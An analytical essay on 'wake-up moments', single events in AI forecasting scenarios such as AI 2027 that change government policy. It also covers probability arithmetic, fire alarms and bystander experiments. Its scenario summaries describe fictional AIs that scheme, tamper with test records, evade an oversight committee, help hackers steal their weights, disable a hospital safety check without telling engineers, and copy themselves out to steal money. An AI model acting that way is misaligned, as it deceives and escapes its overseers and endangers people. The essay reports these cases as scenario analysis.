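# Wake-up moments: single events that change a government's stance in AI scenarios

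## What a wake-up moment is and the steps it assumes

An AI scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years. Some scenarios are forecasts, while others explore a single possible future in detail. Many contain a wake-up moment, a single event that abruptly changes how government officials view AI and leads them to act. Officials who had treated AI as one technology among many begin to hold emergency meetings and issue orders.

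Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tried to make *AI 2027* as concrete and quantitative as they could, which meant depicting only one of many possible futures. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending. Because more capable models keep arriving, an author working this way has to decide, at each date, who in government knows about them and what those people do. Having officials do nothing is also a prediction, and a fairly bold one in a story about very powerful AI.

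Planning documents can avoid predicting how a government will act. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes five contrasting futures and leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies against each future. A forecast has to predict what governments will do, because the actions of the US or Chinese government change what happens next.

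A single event is convenient for scenario writers because it gives a government's change of stance a date and a cause. A change spread over two years of committee meetings is hard to date and even harder to narrate. This may explain why writers like wake-up moments, but it isn't evidence for or against governments behaving this way.

A wake-up moment matters more when a scenario gives advice. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project calls *AI 2027* descriptive and announces a prescriptive successor about roughly how the US government should act as AI takes off. The group argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. A proposal that depends on officials waking up first deserves the same test. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, an essay on the politics of AI, Leicht argues that such proposals are common.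 Leicht describes advocates who pitch politically untenable ideas and, when challenged, reply that an AI-driven shock will soon make those ideas feasible, with each group expecting the shock to favour its own cause.

Scenarios usually use one of three triggers. In a capability demonstration, a test, release or private presentation shows that a model can do something important. An incident is an accident or attack in which AI does harm or nearly does. In a briefing, someone with inside knowledge, perhaps from a company or an intelligence agency, privately tells officials what a model can do or has done. The categories overlap, since a briefing may report a demonstration, but each presents a different difficulty for the scenario writer. A briefing informs the right person but almost nobody else. Everyone may know about an incident within hours, long before anyone establishes AI's role in it.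 A demonstration is clearly about AI, but it injures nobody, and officials can take it as good news for the industry.

### Warning shots and fire alarms

Writers often use two older terms for much the same thing, and both need separating from the wake-up moment.

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger from AI easier to believe, though usage varies. The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a topic entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, limits the term to global catastrophes that raise concern about worse ones. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* also gives a broad sense, which covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern. If an AI system tried to break out of its safeguards and its developers caught it before it did any harm, that would be a warning shot only in the broad sense. The broad sense is more useful for thinking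 about officials, who may well respond to something much smaller than mass death.

Gwern objects to the whole idea in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so one observer sees a narrow escape where another sees a minor bug that the developer has already patched. People who promise to worry once a warning shot arrives are promising only to believe whatever persuades them. This is a good objection to relying on warning shots to persuade people. It no longer holds if the term refers only to the event, whether or not anyone heeds it.

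*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* defines a "convincing warning shot" as one after which more than half of policy-makers want to stop AI development. A wake-up moment only has to persuade enough of the right officials to change a government's stance, and they need not want to stop anything. A government that doubles its AI budget because an event frightened its officials has also had a wake-up moment.

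A fire alarm addresses a different problem, which is that officials who are privately worried about AI keep quiet. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), used the term for a signal that creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He notes that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but people leave when it rings because they know they won't look foolish for doing so. A fire alarm for AI would make it safe in the same way for officials to voice their worries.

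AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* says a fire alarm concerns AI reaching a high level of capability and typically involves no damage, while a warning shot concerns AI doing something dangerous. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can reason across as wide a range of problems as people can.) So an event could be a warning shot without being a fire alarm if it alarmed a few specialists but left each of them unsure what the others thought. A secret briefing is an extreme case, because secrecy prevents common knowledge from forming outside the room. People also disagree about whether AI will ever supply a fire alarm.

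### Stance and measure

A stance is what officials believe and say, while a measure is an order, law, budget or agreement they adopt. A scenario can move from a changed stance to a new measure in one sentence, and readers tend not to question the step.

*Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, which Oliver Guest wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities (Guest, 2023), describes a moment after which the people who matter for a decision worry so much about extreme AI risks that drastic steps against them "become possible, though not inevitable". The concern can have any cause, such as a failure of an AI system, a persuasive book, or a slow drift of opinion that eventually crosses a threshold. A wake-up moment differs in that the cause has to be a single event and officials in the story go on to act.

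Guest gives three reasons why fully convinced actors might still fail to act adequately. The measures may be too hard to put in place, especially quickly. Some people may understand the dangers and decide that the benefits outweigh them. And some measures need cooperation that the parties cannot secure. For example, the United States and China might both want limits on the training of large models, but each refuse them for fear that the other would cheat. *AI 2027* also depicts a change in stance without major action, when AI rises from fifth to second on the US administration's list of priorities but the president still holds off.

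### Six steps in one

Taken apart, the wake-up moment contains at least these steps:

1. The event happens in time, while a measure could still change the outcome.
2. It reaches people with the authority to act.
3. They read it as evidence about AI, and not as an isolated fault.
4. Enough of them agree to act.
5. A measure follows.
6. The measure lasts.

A wake-up moment may come too late, or not at all. Leicht argues that if safeguards block most small-scale misuse, the first harm to get through may come from a determined and well-resourced group and be large. Job losses might accumulate so steadily that no single month stands out. Guest adds that the events most likely to alarm people are ones in which AI looks very powerful or causes great damage, and by the time AI can do that, it may be close to causing something irreversible.

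Who has authority depends on the measure. Guest notes that steps taken by AI companies require people inside those companies to be convinced, while steps taken by governments require conviction in particular parts of government and perhaps among the public. An executive order needs a president, a statute needs a legislature, and a treaty needs at least one foreign government that has reached a similar view, possibly from different evidence. An author who writes only that "the government" wakes up leaves out who has to be convinced for a given measure to pass.

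Officials may not recognize AI's role in an event. Leicht gives the example of a cyberattack that AI made possible but that looks at first like the work of an unusually capable gang. Officials might then tighten the security rules for power companies and leave the AI models alone. That response may be sensible, but their view of AI has not changed, so the event does not count as a wake-up moment.

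A fire alarm would help most with getting officials to agree. Ten officials can each suspect that something is badly wrong and still sit through a meeting without any of them raising it. But a leader with enough personal authority can act without the agreement of the other nine, at least on measures that need only one signature.

The measure also has to stay in force until it is needed. A successor can revoke an order and a legislature can let a budget lapse, so a measure adopted in a week of alarm may be gone before the danger it addressed arrives. A lasting measure also helps only if it is a good one. Leicht suspects that the first shock has the most political influence, because after it the parties have taken positions and draft policies exist. If that shock concerned a side issue such as faked videos, politicians facing a later, more relevant event would already have an AI policy and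 see little reason to start again.

### Multiplying the steps

The chance of the whole sequence is a product of conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each step given that all the earlier steps have happened. With S1 to S6 for the steps and a vertical bar for "given":

P(all six) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1, S2) × … × P(S6 | S1, …, S5)

A scenario can be improbable even if each of its steps is likely. As an invented example, if each of the six factors is 0.8, their product is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. At 0.9 each the product is about 0.53, and at 0.7 it is about 0.12. Six equal factors would each have to exceed about 0.89 for the full sequence to be more likely than not.

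This kind of calculation is easy to abuse. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* cites the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2% by listing six hurdles and assigning 50% to each. After Trump had cleared four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Clearing the early hurdles was evidence that the model behind the later estimates was wrong, and people struggle to foresee how much such evidence should change their estimates. Yudkowsky also warns that people favour middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by listing more stages. Splitting each of the six steps of a wake-up moment in two, and keeping 0.8 for every piece, would lower the answer from 0.26 to 0.07 even though the scenario is the same.

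For wake-up moments, conditioning on the other steps can raise or lower a step's probability. If an event has already persuaded a president and the cabinet, a measure becomes much more likely than it looked from the outside. But if Guest is right that the most persuasive events come late, an event that arrives in time is less likely to persuade. The 0.26 is therefore not an estimate of anything. The formula is useful mainly for finding a step that an author has skipped and asking what probability it would need.

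Yudkowsky also complains that people forget alternative routes to the same result. A government that ignores a demonstration may respond to an accident a year later. If three independent triggers each had the invented 0.26 chance of leading to a lasting measure, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − (1 − 0.26)³, or about 0.60.

Treating the three triggers as independent is generous. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which a long list of possible routes makes an outcome look more probable than it is. The triggers differ in timing, in whom they reach and in how people read them, but the same government has to respond to all of them. Suppose that the last three steps succeed or fail together for every trigger, for example because a divided legislature blocks any measure whatever the cause. The chance that at least one trigger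 gets through the first three steps is then about 0.88, the chance that the government manages the remaining three is about 0.51, and the product is 0.45. Adding more triggers could not raise it above 0.51. More shocks therefore help much more when a government has not noticed AI or has misread it than when it cannot agree on what to do.

These figures don't cover whether the government would restrain AI or speed it up. A president who learns that a new model can break into foreign networks might order its developer to slow down, or might order more copies. Either response is consistent with all six steps. Guest expects people who come to see the dangers of advanced AI to see its benefits too, which is one reason to doubt that alarm leads naturally to caution. The estimate for a scenario in which the event brings lasting restraint therefore needs one more factor, the probability that officials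 who have woken up and agreed to act choose to hold AI back. If that probability were 0.5, the invented 0.26 would become 0.13.

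## How AI scenarios write the moment

*AI 2027* contains half a dozen changes of official stance, most of them partial and some slow, although people often cite it as a story of sudden awakening and one of its chapters is titled "China Wakes Up". Three other texts make useful comparisons. *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series on the race to AGI, predicts that the US government will pay AI little attention for years and then very quickly take charge of its development. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, reworks the group's earlier *AI 2027* with three US companies nearly level. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, contains five scenarios with two endings each.

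The turning points are compared below, where "delay" means the time from the trigger to the first measure. OpenBrain is a fictional US company, and Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 are its successive models.

| Scenario and date | Trigger | Who learns of it | Delay | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, mid-2026 | Warnings from party hawks | Chinese leadership | No clear start | State-led merger of AI research | Race |
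| *AI 2027*, February 2027 | OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 | Security officials, president | Weeks at most | Security clauses in a contract | Security only |
| *AI 2027*, February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | Company leaders, White House | Weeks at most | Military staff at OpenBrain, cyberattacks on China | Race |
| *AI 2027*, May 2027 | Briefing on Agent-3 | President and advisers | Weeks | Security clearances for staff | Security only |
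| *AI 2027*, August 2027 | Months of accelerating progress | White House | Months | Export controls, wiretaps, war plans | Race |
| *AI 2027*, October 2027 | Leaked memo about Agent-4 | Everyone | Weeks | Joint oversight committee | Depends on the ending |
| Situational Awareness, 2026 to 2028 | Mounting results, perhaps a frightening demonstration | Scientists and executives, then officials | Perhaps a year | Government-led AGI project | Race |
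| AI Futures Project, mid-2027 | Four hospital deaths | Everyone | Weeks | Testing law, research money | Restraint |
| AI Futures Project, October 2027 | Leaked memo about Agent-4 | Everyone | Under three weeks | Ordered tests, then a shutdown | Restraint |
| CFG, "Diplomacy", early 2027 | Private demonstration | President | – | None | None |
| CFG, "Diplomacy", late 2027 | A model escapes and steals money | Everyone | Weeks | Pause in releases, summit | Restraint |
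| CFG, "Arms race", 2026 | Private hacking demonstration | National Security Council | Months at most | Secret state project | Race |
| CFG, "Take-off", late 2027 | A whistleblower goes public | Everyone | – | None | Race continues |

### Half a dozen partial awakenings

In *AI 2027*, China's government is the first to commit to the race towards AGI. No single event prompts this, so it isn't strictly a wake-up moment, even though the chapter is titled "China Wakes Up". The General Secretary has long distrusted software companies and preferred manufacturing, but he gives in when hawks in the party warn that China can no longer ignore the race. Companies have to start sharing information at once, and over the following year the best researchers merge into one collective. China builds a secure datacentre zone beside a huge nuclear power plant and sends it more than 80% of the country's new AI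 chips. This centralisation has the vaguest cause of any government measure in the story before autumn 2027, though it is arguably the biggest.

American officials get a proper trigger. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, mainly to stay on good terms with the executive branch. Congress and the courts hardly matter here, because the authors consider them too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to stop the company. What impresses the officials is hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. That is why AI climbs to second place among the administration's priorities. (First place always belongs to whatever crisis is under way.)

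A staff memo then gives the president options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. He defers to advisers from the tech industry, who warn him against damaging a lucrative industry, and settles for extra security clauses in the company's Pentagon contract. The demonstration completes about three of the six steps in a wake-up moment. It comes early and reaches people with authority, who understand that it is about AI but don't agree that it calls for drastic action.

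Chinese spies steal the model soon afterwards, and the White House responds more strongly to the theft than it did to the demonstration. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese developer, which do little damage. This seems realistic, because officials already have procedures for espionage by a known rival and can act on it without first changing their minds about AI.

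By May the president and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3. They agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what follows. The news "percolates slowly" outside their circle. Only about 50 government officials, 15 of them in the White House, are in the secret group that knows what the models can do. Most other politicians and civil servants still underestimate the pace of progress. Few of them have access to the newest models, and talk of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) sounds like science fiction to them. British officials know even less. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the UK's AI institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment, so the promise doesn't cover Agent-3, which is for internal use.

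The July chapter comes close to testing whether a public demonstration can serve as a fire alarm. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 that anyone can try. Everybody now knows that something big is happening and that others know it too, but people still disagree about what it is. External evaluators find that the model, once retrained on public data, could guide amateurs in making a bioweapon. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. Even so, the government takes no new measures in this chapter. Rival companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the president has already taken OpenBrain's side.

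AI 2027 writes that "the reality of the intelligence explosion hits the White House" in August 2027, but it attributes the change to gradual progress in AI. When AI was only doubling or tripling the speed of research, officials could think of it as a set of good personal assistants. Now it speeds up research about 25 times, and AI systems are clearly doing most of the work. The administration tightens export controls on chips, wiretaps OpenBrain employees, and asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese datacentres. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, and agrees with the company on an emergency shutdown system. Officials have woken up to the race with China much more than to the possibility that their own model is dangerous.

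The public doesn't learn that Agent-4 may be working against OpenBrain until October, when a whistleblower leaks the *New York Times* a memo in which the company's safety researchers argue that it is. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. This looks most like the standard wake-up moment, but the White House was already nervous after a year of repeated surprises. The government's response is modest. It amends its contract with the company to create a joint oversight committee, and it considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

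### One leak, two endings

Both endings of *AI 2027* begin with the committee's 6–4 vote. In the race ending the majority keeps Agent-4 running, and in the slowdown ending the majority wants to slow down and reassess. The leak, the public anger and the evidence are the same in both, and only two members need to vote differently to change the result. *AI 2027* therefore shows a successful wake-up moment that still leaves the decision close.

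After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, which understands what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none appears. Few other scenarios consider this problem. If the danger is a deceptive AI that can influence its own monitoring, officials who fail to act on one warning may not get another.

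In this ending, China's leader changes his mind most completely. In November, Chinese safety researchers argue that AI systems are misaligned, meaning that the systems have goals their developers did not intend. Their case leaves the General Secretary "genuinely scared", and he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the US president why he should stop while he is winning, and he carries on. China has gone through nearly every step by this point, but this achieves nothing because the treaty also needs US agreement.

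In the slowdown ending, the committee acts cautiously. After the vote, it leaves Agent-4 running but cuts off the hidden channel through which copies of the model communicate. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies and catch them in contradictory lies. The company switches the model off only after that. Public alarm creates time for the investigation, which produces the evidence that leads to the shutdown. Congress issues subpoenas but passes only some payments for displaced workers.

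The restraint does not last long in its original form either. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of five rival companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Talks with China in December fail. By February 2028, four months after the vote, the president has chosen a strategy of "We win, they lose" and the government is racing again. The pause has still helped, because OpenBrain is now using models that its researchers have better reason to trust.

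Eight months pass between the February demonstration and the October committee. That might be quick for Washington, but by October OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

### Late, then all at once

Aschenbrenner expects a much larger and more abrupt response. The United States will seem inattentive until the government acts "all at once". He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 it will be running some form of AGI project. The leading companies will merge into it more or less voluntarily, and Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He presents this mainly as a prediction, though he also argues at length in the chapter that nothing else would be safe.

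The main precedent is Covid. In late February 2020, Aschenbrenner could see infections growing exponentially while New York's mayor was still encouraging people to see Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. Situational Awareness applies the same mechanism to AI. People struggle to see where exponential growth is heading, so they do very little until the threat is close, when they mount a large but late and crude response.

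Aschenbrenner also thinks that the pressure on officials will keep rising. In 2023 AGI went from a fringe topic to the subject of Senate hearings and international summits, and he expects a couple more years like that to remove any remaining reluctance. Scientists who had doubted that an atomic bomb was possible changed their minds as experimental results came in, and the government followed them. He thinks new AI models will have the same effect on today's doubters. He also expects the first terrifying demonstrations along the way, perhaps of a model that helps novices make bioweapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself. The discovery of Chinese spies inside American labs might also change officials' minds. His prediction rests on the belief that no government would leave such a powerful weapon to a start-up once it understood what the start-up had.

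Covid is a weaker precedent for an AI wake-up moment than it looks, because a stock-market boom mostly reassures people instead of frightening them as a collapse does. Aschenbrenner notes that the market collapse made many people take the virus seriously, and suggests $10 trillion companies and a general AI mania as the equivalent. But in *AI 2027*, the White House points to a soaring stock market to calm a public that dislikes AI.

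The atomic bomb is also an odd precedent for a fast government response, as Aschenbrenner partly concedes. Einstein's 1939 letter to the president led to a committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 in research money. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be just as late and clumsy with AI, and writes that a consensus will form "gradually".

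In both scenarios, officials face one surprise after another for a year or more, but the results differ more than the run-up does. One scenario ends with a committee attached to a company contract, and the other with a national project on the scale of a war effort. Aschenbrenner doesn't commit to a trigger, since the demonstration could be of "something else entirely". Almost any event would therefore fit the forecast, though the dates and the size of the response are specific enough to check.

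### Better reactions and missed warnings

In the AI Futures Project story, the US government responds better. Competition pushes companies to release strong models to the public in spring 2027, and a hospital network uses one to update the software that runs its medication dispensers. The model removes a rarely used safety check to make the system faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Its reasoning records show that it recognised the risk of overdose and went ahead without telling the engineers. By the end of June, Congress has passed a law requiring AI companies to hand over their most capable models for national security tests, and has authorised $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

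That is very fast for Congress, but two details make it more believable. Legislators had long been debating the bill, so nobody had to draft it after the deaths, and anger over unemployment and suicides linked to AI had been building for months. One reader commented on the story that four deaths would be in the news for a day at most, and guessed that it would take about ten thousand to shift opinion that far.

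When the Agent-4 memo leaks in October, the president in this version demands more evidence instead of choosing between two camps. He orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model to test each other under the supervision of the Department of Energy. After a week the results are still inconclusive because Agent-4 has tampered with its records, but the experts think it is more likely than not misaligned. The president has it shut down before the end of the month, but Chinese hackers already have a copy, which Agent-4 helped them steal.

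The story's author, named only as Steven, thinks the job losses and hospital deaths "prime" the public and the government to respond more aggressively to the memo. Wake-up moments might plausibly add up this way, with an early shock having most of its effect later. But the scenario can't support this idea, because Steven's starting assumptions include a somewhat more competent US government, which at least partly explains the better response.

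CFG's "Diplomacy" scenario is an even clearer example of how much depends on the writer's assumptions. In it, safety research published in 2026 reveals that one company's model nearly copied itself to an outside server. Technical experts are alarmed, but the findings are too obscure to hold policymakers' attention. Around the start of 2027, the head of the leading company raises concerns with the president in person and demonstrates a new model. The president responds by hinting to other leaders at a G7 summit that an American company has something "super smart".

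Late that year the same company's model, by then available to millions of people, does copy itself to rented servers. It raises about $140,000 through scams and small thefts before the company and US Cyber Command shut it down. This time AI safety reaches the top of diplomatic agendas within weeks, and the president calls on companies to pause further deployments. The incident is small, but anyone can understand it, and nobody can dismiss it as a laboratory result. But CFG lists "A crisis sparks international cooperation" among the scenario's baseline assumptions, so the wake-up moment is a premise of the story rather than a finding about how governments behave.

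In the "Arms race" scenario, the leading AI company privately shows the National Security Council a model that has found unknown flaws in widely used software, and the president responds by launching a secret project with the three largest AI companies. In *AI 2027*, officials watch a similar demonstration of hacking ability and respond with contract clauses. The responses differ because American leaders in "Arms race" already regard AI as central to their rivalry with China. The demonstration confirms what they believe and gives them a reason to spend money on it.

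In a fourth CFG scenario, "Big AI", officials change their stance on AI over the kind of side issue that worries Leicht, one that has little to do with losing control of AI. Faked videos and images of the president and key allies turn the White House against open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The large companies, which have a commercial interest in the outcome, encourage this in private meetings.

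In "Take-off", no event changes the government's stance in time, even though officials are unusually well informed. They see regular demonstrations, sit on company boards and vet staff. But all of this contact concerns China and cyberattacks, and the president and the security advisers stay sceptical of claims that AI could soon improve itself without human help. A rival company urges the government to slow development, without success. A whistleblower goes public and becomes the target of a smear campaign, whereas the same kind of disclosure leads to a committee in one scenario and a shutdown in another. In one of the two endings of "Take-off", the AI systems have only been pretending to serve people.

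In these stories, restraint mostly follows public events, while private demonstrations lead to secrecy, racing or nothing. The main exception is the General Secretary, who offers a pause while losing the race. The stories should not be counted as independent forecasts. Steven built directly on *AI 2027*, with its authors' help. CFG's "Arms race" also shares much with *AI 2027*, including a secret circle of a few hundred people and Chinese spies who delay a theft because they expect only one chance.

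### Why writers reach for the device

The team wrote *AI 2027* period by period, so it had to choose even the legal form of each government reaction, whether or not it had a strong view. The team says it was not at all confident that it had picked the most likely arrangement for the Pentagon contract, and that it chose a specific one to keep the story concrete. Readers should probably treat the dates of the government's reactions in the same way.

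In making these choices, the team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies reacting to events, and on comments from more than 100 people. Steven's story describes months of upheaval that end in a grand treaty. In a comment on it, Kokotajlo says this seems a little too fast and too optimistic, but takes it seriously because similar things happen "quite often" in the exercises.

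Exercises provide limited evidence about wake-up moments. They can show which moves are open to a president and how other players respond, but they are much less informative about whether a president would notice AI at all. Anyone who takes part in an exercise about AI has already accepted that AI matters, which is the belief a wake-up moment has to produce.

AI 2027 also needs a single moment for its plot, because its two endings have to split somewhere. The October leak makes the public, Congress, the company and the White House face the same question in the same month. The leak depends on the safety team catching Agent-4. AI 2027 considers it "very plausible" that such scheming would go undetected, in which case there would be no memo to leak. The writing style may also make the change seem more sudden. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material to be more engaging, and a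 sudden realisation in the White House makes a better story than a gradual one.

### What the authors claim as prediction

*AI 2027* explicitly claims to be a forecast and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", but with large qualifications. The year 2027 was its single most likely date for AGI, and its median estimates were somewhat later. It describes the story as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and says that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than depicted.

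Those qualifications matter a lot for the passages about government. China's commitment and the first Pentagon contract fall in the better-grounded period, but every American wake-up moment comes after it. If progress were five times slower, the eight months between the February demonstration and the October leak would become forty. An election would fall within that time, and Congress would have years to legislate. Officials might then wake up in a different order, or to different events.

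The team's record gives some reason to take its political forecasts seriously. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021, and the group counts sweeping export controls on AI chips among its successful predictions. That was a correct forecast of an important policy, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict which event will change a president's mind.

AI 2027 also gives its two endings different standing. The race ending was written first, based on what seemed most plausible. The slowdown ending starts from the same point and is based on what would most likely leave humans in control. AI 2027 therefore offers the version in which public alarm leads to a slowdown as a best guess at how things could go well, rather than as a prediction.

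Steven makes a similar claim to *AI 2027*, describing the events as the author's view of what is most likely given the starting assumptions. Aschenbrenner goes furthest and calls the government project inevitable, but leaves open when it will start and whether it will be any good. CFG makes the weakest claim, having chosen plausible, varied and thought-provoking scenarios so that policymakers could test their plans against each one. In one of them an incident transforms diplomacy, which shows that CFG considers this possible and worth preparing for, but not how likely it is.

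## The argument that no clear signal will come

A wake-up moment requires an event that officials can recognise, in time, as a sign of what is coming. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on fire alarms is the best-known argument that no such event will precede AGI. He was answering people who thought AGI was too distant for useful safety work and proposed to start when it was closer. He thought they were waiting for a signal that nobody had specified and that would never come. Officials who plan to act once the danger is clear are in a similar position, though some of his premises apply to them much better than others.

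### Yudkowsky's premises

People who see smoke coming from under a door and stay seated usually explain that it might not be a fire. Yudkowsky thinks they are wrong about why they hesitated. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, so if doubt were holding them back, they would hesitate even more over an alarm. He concludes that they are afraid of looking foolish, because responding to smoke, unlike responding to an alarm, requires a personal judgement that others may laugh at.

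He suggests how readers can test this on themselves. Suppose you give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and this feels too uncertain to act on. Now suppose everyone on Earth gives the same estimate and agrees on the right policy response. If acting suddenly feels much easier, something other than the odds was holding you back, because the odds are the same in both cases.

Yudkowsky then argues that even experts can't tell how near a technology is until it has almost arrived. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Plenty of people have also said "fifty years" and been right, but not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years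 off or two. The date also depends on what the leading project knows, and nearly everyone else judges from their own knowledge.

AI researchers have another reason to misjudge progress. Yudkowsky informally estimated that one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. But researchers at the frontier always work on whatever is hard with current tools, so their work never starts to feel easy, and they can't use that feeling as a warning.

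He also doubts that most confident forecasts rest on any model of progress. At one conference, a panel of prominent researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs scored 50 to 60% at the time, and within months one reached about 70%.

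His other evidence is a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years. Those asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire, since the second group first had to give dates for several particular jobs and may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" later still. Even so, answers that change by 77 years with the wording are not a sound basis for a government's timetable.

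The last premise is that people can always explain a sign away. The first impressive feats that AI achieves will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers mostly learned how far narrow methods could take a computer at chess, and only a little about progress in AI. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, which beat the best players of the board game Go, was better evidence because it relied on more general methods, but he couldn't prove it to anyone who disagreed. Some leading researchers had published statements that they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI's intelligence struck them as magical. Yudkowsky objects that these conditions would be met only around the time AGI existed. He therefore predicts that no sign short of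 "an actual running AGI" will be one that everyone knows and agrees on.

He adds a fallback argument in case a sign does come, which he calls the law of continued failure. Under this law, a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number will not become competent after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers. A country that could respond well to the theft would probably have chosen better passwords beforehand.

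I think the premise about ambiguous signs is the strongest of these, because it gives a reason for the ambiguity to persist. The history is weaker, because Yudkowsky chose his striking examples, Wright and Fermi, for being wrong, and he doesn't count the experts who saw a technology coming. Officials can also respond, at least a little, before experts agree. In 1939, the year of Fermi's doubts, Einstein wrote to the president, and his letter led to a committee.

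### The smoke-filled room

The psychology behind this argument comes from an experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968). Students filled in a questionnaire in a small room while smoke came in through a wall vent. Of 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two confederates told to ignore it, and only one of the ten (10%) reported it. In eight groups of three genuine participants, someone reported the smoke in three groups (38%).

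The 38% is worse than it looks, since any of the three people could have made the report. If each had been as likely to report as a student who was alone, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Eight groups are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but chance alone would almost never produce a fall from 98% to 38%.

Students who stayed put told the experimenters that they had decided there was no fire, and didn't describe themselves as frightened and embarrassed. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two guessed that it was a truth gas. Almost all of them said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. Students in groups were also slower to notice the smoke. The first person in a group to notice it took a median of 20 seconds, compared with less than five seconds for students who were alone.

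This suggests that two steps of a wake-up moment, reading an event as evidence about AI and agreeing to act on it, are hard to separate. An official surrounded by calm colleagues may have sincerely concluded that the event was a software fault, rather than be hiding his worry. A signal that made it safe to speak would then do little for him, because he would have no worry to voice.

### How one person can stop a crowd

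Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, shows how much can depend on a few people. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins. He imagines 100 people in a square who might riot, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, so the person with threshold 1 joins. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

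If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person. A newspaper would describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd acting at time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

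r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r. The jump doesn't depend on the artificial row of thresholds from 0 to 99. If thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25, widening it slightly, past a standard deviation of about 12.2, raises the final number of rioters from about 6 to nearly 100.

The altered crowd has another stable outcome, in which everyone acts. If all 100 people acted at once, each would see 99 others acting and have no reason to stop. A fire alarm could produce this outcome without changing anyone's threshold, but it would have to be public, so that the danger became common knowledge. If each person received the same warning privately, all of them would know about the danger, but the person with threshold 99 would have no reason to expect 99 others to act.

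Officials' inaction is therefore poor evidence of what they privately think. A scenario writer who knew the average level of worry in a government could still badly mispredict its response to an event. Two administrations with almost identical views might react in opposite ways because one had no one willing to be the second to speak up.

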